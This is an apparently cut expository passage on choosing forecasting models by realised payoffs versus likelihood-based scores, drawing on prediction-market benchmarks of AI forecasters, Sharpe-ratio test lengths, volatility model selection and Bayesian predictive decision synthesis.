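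The national result is less decisive than it looks, because all 30 days of bets depended on one election and so amount to little more than a single bet. Kalshi gave Donald Trump an average chance of about 57%, while The Economist's model stayed close to 50%. A trader who believed the model therefore bought a contract on Kamala Harris every day, at an average of roughly 43 cents, and lost every bet. Had Harris won, the same trades would have more than doubled the trader's money. The seven battleground states add less evidence than seven independent elections would, because polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states, and Trump won all seven.

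In the House districts, FiveThirtyEight had the better Brier score in 20 of the 24 contests. But Kalshi had opened those contracts only six days before the election, and people traded just $236,000 on them, or about $1,700 per contract per day. A large bet would have moved the price, so the return of 58 cents per dollar was available only on small stakes. Crane and Strumpf think that low trading volume made the prices less accurate, but they acknowledge that the sample is too small to rule out chance.

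Profits can also come from an exchange's rules. Crane and Strumpf describe an earlier study of the 2020 election in which someone trading on FiveThirtyEight's forecasts at PredictIt, another exchange, would have profited only from near-certain contracts. Fees and limits on each trader's position had kept the prices of those contracts below $1, so the profit didn't show that FiveThirtyEight forecast better than the market.

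### Scoring the lead over the market

An evaluator can compare forecasters with the market without simulating any trades. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, describe a benchmark in which AI agents submit sealed probabilities for Polymarket questions before a deadline. An agent's Alpha Score is

market's Brier score − agent's Brier score,

where the market's forecast is the midpoint price at the deadline. If the price is 0.60, the agent says 0.80 and the event happens, the agent scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. If the event doesn't happen, the agent scores 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. An agent that copies the market always scores exactly zero.

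Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object to ranking forecasters by profit because profit also depends on timing, stake sizes and appetite for risk. They cite a trial in which six AI models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%.

The Alpha Score is Gu and colleagues' profit formula without the disagreement term, so it is a stricter test than profit. In the opening example, the forecast of 0.80 has an expected Alpha Score of −0.08, even though betting on it makes money. The score suits an evaluator who wants to know whose probabilities are closest to the truth. A trader looking for mispriced contracts might still prefer the bold forecaster to one who copies the market.

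Small leads over the market take many forecasts to confirm. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that if forecasts typically differ from the price by 0.15, detecting a true lead of 0.02 takes about 350 independent forecasts, and detecting a lead of 0.01 takes about 1,400. GPT-5's lead in Prophet Arena was only 0.003, which would take about 15,000 forecasts to detect under the same assumptions. The leaderboard in the *Foresight Arena* paper is simulated. After 350 forecasts, three artificial agents with a real advantage were ahead of the market, but none of the leads was statistically significant.

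### Which stakes suit which claim

The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes one of Prophet Arena's most successful bets. The model o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning a match when the market price was 11 cents, and Toronto won. The table shows what this bet would have earned under four staking rules.

| Stake | Gain if Toronto wins | Loss if it doesn't | Claim the rule suits |
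|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $8.09 | $1.00 | Equal sums on every forecast would make money |
| One contract | $0.89 | $0.11 | The forecasts pick out underpriced contracts |
| 2(p − q) contracts | $0.34 | $0.04 | An advantage in Brier score can be turned into profit |
| Kelly, with $1 of wealth | $1.73 | $0.21 | The forecasts would make wealth grow |

A fixed sum buys more contracts when the price is low, so long shots can dominate the average return. If 99 bets of $1 return 90 cents each on average, one win like Toronto's raises the average over 100 bets to 98 cents. That 8-cent rise is about the difference between the market's return in Prophet Arena and the best model's. Buying one contract each time limits the effect of any single win. Crane and Strumpf also tried stakes in proportion to the disagreement, which didn't turn any gain into a loss or any loss into a gain.

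A forecaster who scores better than the market can still lose money if the stakes are based on a different scoring rule. Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, whose true probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The market's prices are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the forecaster's probabilities are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster has a slightly better expected Brier score. A Kelly bettor who follows the forecaster loses 28% of their wealth on average, which Gu and colleagues attribute to Kelly's assumption that the forecast is true. The growth formula also implies a loss, because the forecaster's expected log score is −2.73 and the market's is −2.09. Stakes based on the Brier score would make a profit on average in this case.

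Even a suitable rule has to be tested on enough separate bets. Gu and colleagues gave an AI agent $200 to trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. The agent used the Gemini 3 model and based its stakes on the Brier score. It paid real prices and $26 in fees, and finished with $361, a gain of 80%. It traded in 129 markets and won about half its bets. Without its three best and three worst trades, the gain would have been 24%.

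## How reliable is a model choice based on realised payoffs?

A trading record like the AI agent's mixes skill with luck, and separating the two can take many years. Suppose a strategy earns an average of 5% a year above the riskless rate with a standard deviation of 10%, so that its true annual Sharpe ratio is 0.5. If returns are independent, the average over T years has a standard error of 10%/√T. Dividing the average return by its standard error gives a test statistic whose expected value is

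0.5 × √T.

The statistic has to exceed 1.96 to differ from zero at the 5% level, which takes (1.96/0.5)², or about 15 years. A strategy this good then has a 50% chance of passing the test, and it needs about 31 years for an 80% chance. Using daily returns doesn't help, because a day's average return is smaller relative to its noise, which exactly offsets the larger number of observations.

### Telling two strategies apart

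Choosing between two models means comparing their payoffs with each other, and similar models may differ only slightly. If two strategies have the same volatility, Sharpe ratios S_A and S_B, and a correlation of ρ between their returns, the time needed is

T = 1.96² × 2(1 − ρ)/(S_A − S_B)².

The table shows the result for true Sharpe ratios of 0.5 and 0.4.

| Correlation between the two strategies' returns | Years needed |
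|---|---|
| 0 | 768 |
| 0.5 | 384 |
| 0.9 | 77 |
| 0.99 | 8 |

A high correlation between two strategies' returns shortens the time needed to tell which has the higher Sharpe ratio, because luck affects both in much the same way. But models that lead to similar trades also tend to have similar Sharpe ratios, and halving the difference between the ratios quadruples the time needed.

A user can't wait 77 years to choose a strategy. With a correlation of 0.9, the strategy with the higher average return over ten years is the better one about 76% of the time, which leaves about a one-in-four chance of choosing the worse one.

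These calculations assume that no single period dominates the average. Suppose another strategy has a 4% chance of losing 30% each month and otherwise earns 1%. It loses 0.24% a month on average, yet it has a 38% chance of getting through a two-year test without a crash, in which case its record would show a gain every month and no volatility. The likelihood can't detect a crash that hasn't happened either, but it better reflects how weak the evidence is. After 24 months without a crash, the likelihood ratio favours a model that rules out crashes over one that gives them a 4% monthly probability by only 2.7 to one.

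### What a threshold decision throws away

Another reason payoffs from yes-or-no decisions are noisy is that they distinguish between two models only when the models' forecasts fall on opposite sides of the user's threshold.

Suppose the grower can again protect a crop for 20 against a loss of 100, and the true probability of frost is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across nights. One model always forecasts the true probability. The other is too cautious, and its forecasts lie a fifth of the way from the true probability to 0.5. The two models lead to different actions only when the true probability is between 0.125 and 0.2, which happens on 7.5% of nights. On those nights, only the cautious model leads the grower to protect the crop. Following the accurate model instead saves 20 if there is no frost and loses an extra 80 if there is.

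| Measure used to compare the models | Nights until the expected test statistic reaches 1.96 | Chance of choosing the worse model after a year |
|---|---|---|
| The grower's costs | 5,000 | 29% |
| Brier score | 460 | 4% |
| Log score | 370 | 3% |

All three measures favour the accurate model in the long run, and following it saves the grower an average of 0.28 a night. But the models lead to different actions on only about 27 nights a year, and frost occurs on four or five of those. One or two extra frosts can reverse the ranking by cost. The grower would therefore choose much more reliably by the log score, even if they care only about costs.

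Payoffs can be less noisy than this. In the opening frost example, models A and B lead the grower to different actions on half of all days. B's cost advantage reaches 1.96 standard errors after about 165 days and A's log score advantage after about 161, so the two measures are almost equally precise even though they favour different models.

### When likelihood chose the better portfolio model

The best-known evidence that payoffs can be a poor basis for choosing a model comes from forecasts of several assets' volatility and how their returns move together. *Selecting volatility forecasting models for portfolio allocation purposes* (Becker, Clements and colleagues, 2015) compared how well different loss functions distinguish between models that produce such forecasts for portfolio allocation. A likelihood-based loss function did better than the others, including those based on the portfolio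 application itself. Becker and colleagues conclude that the intended use of a forecast is not necessarily the most effective basis for choosing a model.

An earlier thesis by one of the study's authors, Doolan (2011), *Evaluating multivariate volatility forecasts*, investigates the same question by analysis, simulation and an empirical comparison of 43 models. The models used either daily squared returns or realised volatility, which is usually calculated from price changes within the day. Doolan compared four measures:

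- QLIKE, a loss based on the likelihood
- mean squared error
- the variance of a portfolio built from the forecasts
- the utility of such a portfolio

QLIKE distinguished between the models best, followed by portfolio variance and then squared error. Portfolio utility could not distinguish between them. *Evaluating multivariate volatility forecasts*, a paper with the same title as the thesis, also found that utility-based methods were poor at identifying the best forecasts and that statistical methods were better.

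For a single asset with return r and forecast variance h, QLIKE is

log h + r²/h,

apart from constants. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) explains that this is the log score of a normal distribution with its sign reversed and its scale changed. For several assets with forecast covariance matrix H, it becomes log det H + r′H⁻¹r.

The portfolio measures first turn H into positions. A common choice is the minimum-variance portfolio, whose weights are

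w = H⁻¹1/(1′H⁻¹1),

where 1 is a list of ones. The correct covariance matrix gives the lowest expected variance, so an evaluator can rank forecasts by the variance of the resulting portfolios. *Multivariate Volatility Forecast Evaluation*, a blog post, applies the idea to nine exchange-traded funds, estimating covariances on about nine years of data and checking the portfolios' variance over the following year.

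A small calculation helps explain Doolan's ranking of the likelihood and the two portfolio measures. It assumes two uncorrelated assets whose returns are normally distributed with the same mean and a daily volatility of 1%. The table shows how long each measure takes to distinguish the correct forecast from a wrong one. The utility column is for an investor with risk aversion γ = 3 who holds the minimum-variance portfolio.

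| Error in the forecast | QLIKE | Portfolio variance | Portfolio utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset's variance halved | 82 days | 146 days | 1,200 years |
| Both assets' variances halved | 41 days | Never | Never |

Portfolio utility does so badly because it includes the portfolio's return. An investor using the wrong forecast moves a sixth of their wealth from one asset to the other, and the random daily gap between the two assets' returns is far larger than the penalty for the extra risk. Portfolio variance removes most of this noise, but it still reduces each day's returns to a single number.

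The error in the second row doesn't change the portfolio, so it doesn't affect the portfolio measures. *Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection* (2026) uses this property to explain why models that pool information across many stocks produced good minimum-variance portfolios. Those models forecast the stocks' relative volatilities accurately, and an error common to all stocks has no effect on the weights. Such an error still matters to an investor who also decides how much to invest in total.

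Portfolio variance sometimes separates models clearly, and it may then favour a different model from the likelihood. *Parsimonious and Flexible Parameterizations for Realized Covariance Matrix Models* (2026) compared covariance models on stocks in the Dow Jones index. Log-HE-BEKK was the best model under QLIKE, but under portfolio variance the related Lin-HE-BEKK significantly outperformed all the others. The advantage of likelihood in Becker and colleagues' study therefore does not imply that the two measures will generally lead to the same model.

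### Testing a difference in utility

The standard test for comparing two forecasting methods dates from a 1995 paper by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. It also works for payoffs. The evaluator calculates the difference in utility between the two models in each period, d_t, and then

√n × (average of d_t)/(standard deviation of d_t),

where n is the number of periods. When differences in nearby periods are correlated, the standard deviation needs an adjustment. The figures of 1.96 in this section come from the simple version of this test.

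If switching models takes no money or effort, the user should normally prefer the model with the higher average payoff, even if the difference is not statistically significant. A significance test matters more when adopting a new model takes substantial money or effort, or when there is reason to keep a simpler model unless the evidence against it is strong. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models*, note that adding such a test to a forecasting contest tends to favour simpler models, and they use simulations to examine whether this makes the chosen forecasts more accurate.

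The result can also depend on the user's risk aversion. Barendse and Patton (2020), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, point out that researchers usually test utility at one or a few values of risk aversion, although economists don't agree on the right value. Barendse and Patton instead calculate the test statistic across a range of values and take the largest result. To find out how large it could be by chance, they repeatedly resample the data in blocks of consecutive periods, which preserves correlations over time.

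Barendse and Patton run the test in both directions. If model A is significantly better for some values of risk aversion and never significantly worse, they say that A dominates. If each model is significantly better for some values, the choice depends on the decision-maker's risk aversion. If neither test finds a significant difference, the models may be equally good or the data may be too noisy to distinguish them. They treat this procedure as informative about dominance, not as a formal test of it.

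In one application, they compared equal investment in 30 US industries with minimum-variance portfolios, using monthly returns from 1926 to 2017.

| Range of risk aversion | p-value, equal weights better somewhere | p-value, minimum variance better somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.01 or less | About 0.85 |
| 5 to 10 | About 0.2 | About 0.2 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.01 or less | About 0.2 |

Equal weights dominated over the full range, but the evidence for this came from investors with low risk aversion. For more risk-averse investors, 91 years of data were not enough to distinguish the two strategies.

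The usual alternative is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of values tested. For risk aversion from 1 to 10, its p-value rose from 0.02 with ten values to 0.56 with 250 on the same data. The correction treats the 250 tests as separate chances of error, although investors with almost identical risk aversion get almost identical results.

Testing a wide range of losses does, however, make the better model harder to detect. In a simulation, Barendse and Patton compared two volatility models' forecasts of the 5% quantile of returns over 2,000 periods. A test on one standard loss function detected the better model 49% of the time, compared with only about 15% for a test covering all suitable loss functions. A user who knows their own loss function can therefore learn more from the same data.

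### Searching through many models

The more models an evaluator tries, the better the luckiest one will look, a problem statisticians call data snooping. Suppose a researcher tests 100 worthless strategies with independent returns over ten years. The best of them will have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 on average, well above the good strategy's 0.5, and at least one will almost certainly pass an ordinary 5% test.

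Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, corrects for the luck involved in picking the best of many models by testing the whole search. The evaluator calculates each model's average advantage over a benchmark and records the largest. The evaluator then subtracts each model's average advantage from its results, so that no model has a real one, and resamples the same periods for all models. Repeating the resampling many times shows how large the best advantage would be by luck alone. Using the same periods for every model preserves the correlations between their payoffs, so 100 versions of nearly the same strategy raise the best advantage expected from luck much less than 100 unrelated strategies would.

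The correction works only if it accounts for every strategy the researcher tried. Payoff studies involve many choices besides the model, such as the staking rule, trading costs and position limits. In the prediction-market tests, changing only the staking rule could turn a large profit into a total loss. A researcher who tries five staking rules on each of 20 models has tried 100 strategies. Likelihood comparisons are also open to data snooping, but they involve no staking rule.

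Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason proposed the model confidence set for comparing models when there is no natural benchmark. The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they have the same expected loss. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst model and tests the rest again, until the remaining models are statistically indistinguishable. With a 95% confidence level and enough data, the final set contains the best model at least 95% of the time.

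*The Model Confidence Set package for R* (2014) describes a package that accepts any table of losses, so a user can enter costs or negative utilities directly. The noisier these losses are, the more models will remain in the confidence set. A large set shows that the payoff record can't justify choosing a single model.

### Choosing while the data arrive

A company that runs two forecasting models side by side may want to check the results every month and stop once one is clearly better. An ordinary significance test is unreliable when repeated this way, because if the models are equally good, ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time.

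Frazier and Poskitt (2025), in *Sequential Scoring Rule Evaluation for Forecast Method Selection*, adapt a method that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. For two forecasting methods Q and P, whose scores are penalties, they track

C = exp[total score of Q − total score of P].

The user selects Q if C falls to a lower limit, selects P if C rises to an upper limit, and otherwise waits for another observation. With log scores, C is the likelihood ratio. In Wald's original setting, where one of two candidate distributions is exactly right, limits of 1/19 and 19 keep the probability of each kind of error to about 5%.

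For other scores, the right limits depend on unknown features of the data. Frazier and Poskitt therefore use e-values, which are non-negative measures of evidence. If the hypothesis under test is true, an e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the probability that it is 20 or more is at most 5%. In their simulations, tests based on e-values were more powerful than common tests where the common tests were likely to fail.

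If the data run out before C reaches a limit, the user can select whichever method is ahead, but Frazier and Poskitt warn that this can raise error rates appreciably. They suggest reserving enough test data to make running out unlikely. For example, if C takes 100 forecasts on average to reach a limit, it will reach one within 1,000 forecasts at least 90% of the time.

When this method is applied to payoffs, the value of C depends on their units, so recording costs in cents instead of dollars raises it to the hundredth power. Part of the theory also requires the average of such exponentials to be finite, which rules out heavy-tailed payoffs that have no limit on gains or losses. Stopping early doesn't correct a mismatch between the score and the decision. In the opening frost example, a sequential test on log scores would typically select model A within about 40 days, but the grower with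 cheap protection needs model B.

### A precise measure of the wrong target or a noisy measure of the right one

With unlimited data, a user should choose by payoffs, provided the decision stays the same. With limited data, the better measure depends on how likely the two rankings are to agree. Let π be the probability that the model with the better expected log score also has the better expected payoff. In the example with the cautious model, a year of log scores identifies its own favourite 97% of the time, and a year of costs identifies the cheaper model 71% of the time. If the measures were equally precise when the rankings disagreed, choosing by log score would be more reliable when

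0.97π + 0.03(1 − π) > 0.71,

or when π is above about 72%. After ten years, costs would identify the cheaper model about 95% of the time, so the user would have to be about 95% sure that the rankings agree. The size of a mistake matters too. Choosing the wrong model costs this grower only 0.28 a night in the example with the cautious model, but 5 a night if the choice is between A and B.

One way to combine the two measures is to screen models by likelihood and then choose among those that pass by payoff. The screen has to be loose, because a strict one would soon remove model B, which the grower with cheap protection needs. A screen that removed only models with worse log scores than a constant forecast would keep both A and B.

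Another compromise is to average over nearby decisions. In the example with the cautious model, averaging the costs for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3 reduces the time needed from 5,000 nights to about 1,250, because many more forecasts affect the result. For models A and B, the same average still favours B, unlike the Brier score, which averages over all thresholds. But choosing B this way takes about 290 days instead of 165, because the models' costs differ little or not at all at many of the added thresholds.

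Smoothing the decision itself, unlike averaging over thresholds, can make the score improper. Suppose an evaluator assumes that the grower protects none of the crop at a forecast of 0.1, all of it at 0.3, and a proportional share in between, while full protection still costs 20. If the true probability of frost is 0.25, a forecast of 0.25 leads the grower to protect three-quarters of the crop, at an expected cost of 21.25. Exaggerating the forecast to 0.3 lowers the expected cost to 20, so forecasting the true probability does not give the best expected score.

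An evaluator can also simulate payoffs by generating thousands of possible outcomes from a reference model and averaging what each candidate's user would gain or lose. This removes the luck of a single history, but the result depends on the reference model. If the evaluator simulated frost from model A, following A would appear to save the grower with cheap protection 2.50 a day compared with following B, when it actually costs 5 a day more. A candidate that is also the reference model can never do worse than another candidate in this comparison, because its Bayes act maximises expected payoff under its own probabilities.

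## How can decision outcomes enter Bayesian model weights?

A user who can't tell which of two models is better can mix their forecasts instead of picking one. In the opening frost example, an equal mix of models A and B forecasts 0.225 on low-risk days and 0.75 on high-risk days. The grower with a threshold of 0.2 then protects every day and pays 20, and the grower with a threshold of 0.7 protects only on high-risk days and pays 50. Each grower pays the same as with whichever model is better for that grower.

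Statisticians often set the weights by Bayesian model averaging (BMA). The user gives each model a prior probability, often the same for all, and updates it by Bayes' rule. Martin, Frazier and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Forecasting in Economics and Finance*, set out the standard formula:

weight of model j ∝ prior probability of model j × density of the past data under model j.

A model's density for the past data is the product of the densities it gave to each observation beforehand. With equal priors, the ratio of two models' weights is their likelihood ratio. In the frost example, A's expected lead reaches odds of two to one after about nine days. Once A has more than two-thirds of the weight, the mixed forecast on low-risk days falls below 0.2, and the grower with cheap protection stops protecting on those days. More data increases A's weight further.

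This grower would do no better by choosing the weights that maximise the mixture's own log score. Those weights give A about 82%, and the mixture then forecasts 0.18 on low-risk days, which is still below the threshold.

### Two portfolios from one forecast

Likelihood cannot distinguish between two candidates that share a forecast and differ only in how they use it. Suppose two investors use the same predictive distribution for asset returns, but one builds a portfolio with an expected return of 0.05% a day and the other targets 0.15%. The observed returns always have the same density under both candidates, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Bayesian model averaging keeps the two at their initial weights even if one portfolio makes money for years and the other loses it.

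Tallman and West (2023) ran into this problem in *Bayesian Predictive Decision Synthesis* when they tested three forecasting models with two return targets. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) always split each model's weight evenly between the targets, so the combined target stayed at 0.1% a day.

A defender of BMA could reply that it was never meant to choose a return target, and that the investor should average the forecasts first and then pick the portfolio that maximizes their own utility. This is sound if one of the models is right. If all of them are wrong, past payoffs can show which errors have been expensive for this investor, which the likelihood doesn't measure.

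### Weights from past utility

The simplest remedy replaces the log-likelihood with past utility. If U_j is the total utility that a user would have received by following model j, then

weight of model j ∝ prior probability of model j × exp(τU_j).

*Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models* (Lavine, Lindon and West, 2019) calls these weights Gibbs model probabilities. BMA is the special case in which U_j is the predictive log-likelihood and τ is 1.

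The exponential comes from a compromise between past results and prior beliefs. Among all possible weights w, these maximise

τ Σ w_j U_j − KL(w‖prior),

so a model gains weight for its record, but the weights pay a penalty for moving away from the prior. With τ at zero, the prior never changes. With a very large τ, the model with the best record takes everything.

Log scores have a natural value of τ, but for costs the user has to choose one. The grower with cheap protection can expect to save 500 over 100 days by following B instead of A. With τ = 0.01, that saving gives odds of about 150 to one in B's favour, and with τ = 0.001 only 1.6 to one. The smaller value is enough for this grower, because the mixture leads to the right action whenever B has more than a third of the weight. It is also safer, because the saving over 100 days has a standard deviation of about 330, and with τ = 0.01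 a change of one standard deviation changes the odds by a factor of 27.

In 2016, Davide Pettenuzzo and Francesco Ravazzolo applied a similar idea to US stock returns. They let each model's weight depend on its past performance under an investor's utility function, and reported better results than existing combination methods on statistical and economic measures.

### Scoring the forecasts a user needs

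Some methods score models only on the forecasts that matter to the user, without using payoffs. Lavine and colleagues point out that BMA weights models by their one-step-ahead forecasts, although a central bank may care more about inflation two years ahead. Their method, adaptive variable selection, uses Gibbs weights based on the log score at the horizon the user cares about, and gives older forecasts less weight. With monthly data and their discount factor of 0.98, a forecast's influence halves in about three years.

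In a simulation, an outcome depended on two variables, one whose effect changed quickly over time and one whose effect was fairly steady. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) nearly always included the fast-changing variable, which helps predict the next observation. Adaptive variable selection, scored on forecasts 25 steps ahead, always left that variable out, because today's estimate of its effect is little use for predicting its effect that far ahead. Adaptive variable selection gave more accurate point forecasts than BMA at every horizon from 1 to 25 steps.

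Lavine and colleagues then forecast US inflation, consumption and the ten-year Treasury yield each month from 1996 to 2016. Each series had up to 39 possible predictors, too many to try every combination, so each month the method started from the current model and searched nearby ones by adding, removing or swapping one predictor at a time. With weights based on forecasts 24 months ahead, it had a better log score than BMA at that horizon, but BMA was more accurate at short horizons. It also favoured different predictors, such as inflation and consumption a year earlier. When Lavine and colleagues instead scored the whole path of the next 24 months, the method forecast about as well as BMA in the short term and better further ahead.

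Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2019), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, apply exponential weights to the parameter values within a model family, or to the weights in a mixture. The posterior is proportional to

prior(θ) × exp(w × total score of P_θ on past data),

where w sets how strongly the data count. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the forecast with the best expected score, whether or not the family contains the truth. It is thus a Bayesian relative of fitting a model to the decision, and has the same advantage under misspecification. Updating in one batch or in two gives the same posterior.

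In simulations by Loaiza-Maya and colleagues with misspecified models, updating on a given score almost always gave the best new forecasts by that score. For daily returns on the S&P 500 and a dollar index, updating on accuracy in the tails gave better estimates of the loss that should be exceeded on only a small, fixed share of days. They also used 23,000 annual series from the M4 forecasting competition, which graded prediction intervals by their width plus a penalty for outcomes outside them. Fitting a standard smoothing model to that score almost always beat fitting it by maximum likelihood, and in many cases it also beat the competition's four top-ranked methods.

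### Predictive decision synthesis, step by step

Gibbs weights are based on past results. Tallman and West's method, Bayesian predictive decision synthesis (BPDS), also uses the results that each model forecasts for its own decision.

Bayesian predictive decision synthesis (BPDS) builds on model weights that depend on the outcome. In an interview, *A Conversation with Mike West* (2025), West credits a group at the Bank of England with a convincing example. One model may forecast inflation better when inflation is high and another when it is low, so each should get more weight in its own part of the combined distribution. BPDS makes a model's weight depend on how well its recommended action would turn out under each outcome.

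The method has six steps:

1. The user gives each model an initial weight π_j. It can come from BMA, from past utility or from a judgement that all the models are equally good.
2. The user adds a baseline model with a very wide predictive distribution, in case all the other models are wrong.
3. For each model, the user finds the action x_j that would be best if that model were true.
4. The user chooses a score s_j(y, x_j) for taking that action when the outcome is y. It can be a list of several scores, such as one for return and one for risk.
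5. The user works out the average score expected under the initial mixture, sets a slightly higher target, and tilts the mixture until its expected score reaches the target.
6. The user chooses the final action by maximising expected utility under the tilted mixture.

The tilt in the fifth step multiplies the joint probability of model j and outcome y by an exponential factor:

f(y, j) ∝ π_j p_j(y) exp(τ s_j(y, x_j)).

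A target determines one value of τ for each score. Among all distributions with the target expected score, the resulting distribution has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the initial mixture. For a small improvement ε in a single score, τ is approximately ε divided by the variance of the score. The procedure reduces to BMA when τ is zero, the baseline has no weight, and the initial weights come from BMA.

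The factor moves weight to models with high expected scores. It also changes each model's forecast by raising the probability of outcomes for which the model's action scores well. Tallman and West therefore say that the result isn't a traditional predictive distribution.

### Does tilting reward optimism?

An obvious objection is that a model can predict good results because it is wrong. The frost example can test this on a low-risk day, when the true probability of frost is 0.3, for the grower whose protection costs 20. Models A and B start with equal weights, and for simplicity there is no baseline.

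Model A forecasts 0.15, so its user leaves the crop unprotected and expects to pay 15. Model B forecasts 0.3, so its user protects the crop and pays 20. These two expected costs average 17.50, but A's action actually costs 30 on average.

| Target for expected cost | Weight on A | A's forecast after tilting | Mixed forecast | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.50 (no tilt) | 50.0% | 0.150 | 0.225 | Protect |
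| 15.75 (10% lower) | 50.5% | 0.116 | 0.207 | Protect |
| 14.00 (20% lower) | 51.4% | 0.083 | 0.189 | Leave unprotected |

The more ambitious target leads the grower to the wrong action. The weights hardly change, and most of the error comes from the tilt lowering A's forecast probability of frost, because A's action does badly if there is frost. B's forecast stays at 0.3, since its user pays 20 whether or not there is frost. After the 20% tilt, the grower expects to pay 18.90 by leaving the crop unprotected, which is less than the 20 for protecting it, but will cost 30.

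Tallman and West anticipate this problem and offer several safeguards. The most useful is to base the initial weights on past performance, which reduces the weight of models that have predicted better outcomes than occurred. If B had 90% of the initial weight because of its past performance, a target 20% below the expected cost would lower the mixed forecast only from 0.285 to 0.23, and the grower would still protect.

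Another safeguard is to ask for only small improvements, though it is hard to judge in advance what counts as small. Chernis, Koop and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Synthesis in Monetary Policy*, monitor the effective sample size, which is the number of unweighted simulated outcomes that would be as informative as the reweighted ones, here given as a percentage of the number simulated. A value near 100% means very little tilting. In the frost example, it is still 98% when the decision changes, because a forecast close to a threshold needs little tilting to cross it.

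The wide baseline gives some weight to outcomes that are unlikely under all the other models. Both teams also recommend scores with an upper limit, or with both upper and lower limits, so that a few extreme outcomes can't dominate the tilt.

The same mathematics can also make a user more cautious. *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) finds the worst expected loss among all distributions within a fixed Kullback-Leibler divergence of the original. The worst-case distribution is again an exponential tilt, but toward outcomes with high losses. In the frost example, a tilt of this kind with the same divergence as the 20% tilt raises the probability of frost from 0.225 to about 0.29, so the grower protects the crop.

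*General Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* (2024) avoids the need to choose a target score. Each expert provides a predictive distribution for the loss from following their advice, and the decision-maker combines these distributions by minimising a loss. So far the evidence for this method comes from simulations.

### A control problem with ten observations

Tallman and West's first test resembles a central bank setting an interest rate to steer inflation. The user chooses a control setting x to bring an outcome y close to 1 while keeping x near its current value of 1. In the true model, y rises by 1.2 for each unit increase in x and also depends on one other variable.

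Three candidate regressions were fitted to ten simulated observations. One used only x, one used the correct two variables, and one added an irrelevant variable. All had equal initial weights in BPDS. The target score was the highest expected score among the candidates, including the baseline, with each candidate's decision evaluated under its own model. The loss combines the squared distance of y from its target value with a penalty for moving x. The table also includes two reference points calculated from the true equation.

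| Method | Setting chosen | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| BPDS | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| Baseline alone | 1.06 | 0.61 |
| No change | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Regression with the correct variables | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| BMA | 1.09 | 1.21 |

BMA gave about 95% of the weight to the regression with the correct variables. But ten observations were too few to estimate that regression well, and the user would have done better by not changing the setting.

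BPDS had a loss 0.74 lower than BMA's. Using equal weights alone accounts for 0.63 of that reduction, which leaves 0.11 for the tilting and the rule for the final decision. That rule also discouraged settings that needed more tilting to reach the target score. These figures come from one simulated data set, so the ranking of the methods could easily change in another.

### Thirteen assets over 325 days

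The portfolio test used daily prices of 13 assets, including currencies and market indices. Tallman and West fitted the models to data up to the end of 2008 and tested them on the next 325 trading days, to March 2010. The three forecasting models differed in how fast their volatility estimates adapted. Pairing each model with each of the two return targets gave six candidates.

The score had two parts. With r as the portfolio's return and r* as a target of 0.1% a day, they were

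r and −½(r − r*)².

Each day, the tilt was set to raise the expected return by 5% and lower the expected squared distance from r* by 10%. The initial weights came from past scores, with older scores counting for less.

BPDS finished with a higher cumulative return and a higher Sharpe ratio than BMA. Much of its lead came from betting against the euro more aggressively in late 2009, as the eurozone's debt crisis developed. A 15-month record that depends on one episode is weak evidence of skill. Tallman and West also tested weights based on past scores without the forward-looking tilt, and these did worse than BMA. They blame the limits they had placed on τ, which left too little difference between the weights of models with good and bad records.

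BPDS also pursued higher returns than BMA did. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the tilting strengths for the two scores, an investor who values a return at

τ₁r − ½τ₂(r − r*)²

likes a return of r* + τ₁/τ₂ best. The final portfolio used that figure as its target, which put it between 0.1% and 0.2% a day, while BMA stayed at 0.1%. A higher target can raise returns without any improvement in the weights. It can change the Sharpe ratio too, because the positions had to add up to 100% of wealth and a new target meant a different mix of assets.

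### Currencies from 2019 to 2021

In a later study, *Predictive Decision Synthesis for Portfolios*, Tallman and West (2024) partly separated the two effects. They tested nine currencies against the dollar, beginning with 27 combinations of forecasting model and return target. They chose seven by their results in 2015–2018 and kept 2019–2021 for the test. The initial weights depended only on forecasting accuracy, so a model with good forecasts but poor portfolios could still get a high initial weight.

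In the first version, BPDS could raise its return target to at most twice the initial one. BPDS beat ordinary BMA at every setting of the target score. Tallman and West then gave BMA a doubled return target as well, and BPDS did no better than this version of BMA. They conclude that most of the gain had come from the higher target and less from the tilting.

Tallman and West next adjusted the target scores for how much each part of the score varies. Returns rose sharply, but the portfolios' target return was now almost 0.35% a day, which they considered too aggressive. A third version put more emphasis on risk. It limited the average increase in the daily return target to 0.05 or 0.10 percentage points, calibrated on earlier data. The table shows its Sharpe ratios for one-day portfolios. Each range covers six sizes of tilt, intended to raise the expected return by between 1% and 20%.

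| Year | BMA | BPDS, limit of 0.05 points | BPDS, limit of 0.10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.17 | 2.19–2.21 | 2.12–2.16 |
| 2020 | 0.23 | 0.13–0.26 | 0.14–0.18 |
| 2021 | 0.88 | 1.84–1.98 | 2.24–2.34 |

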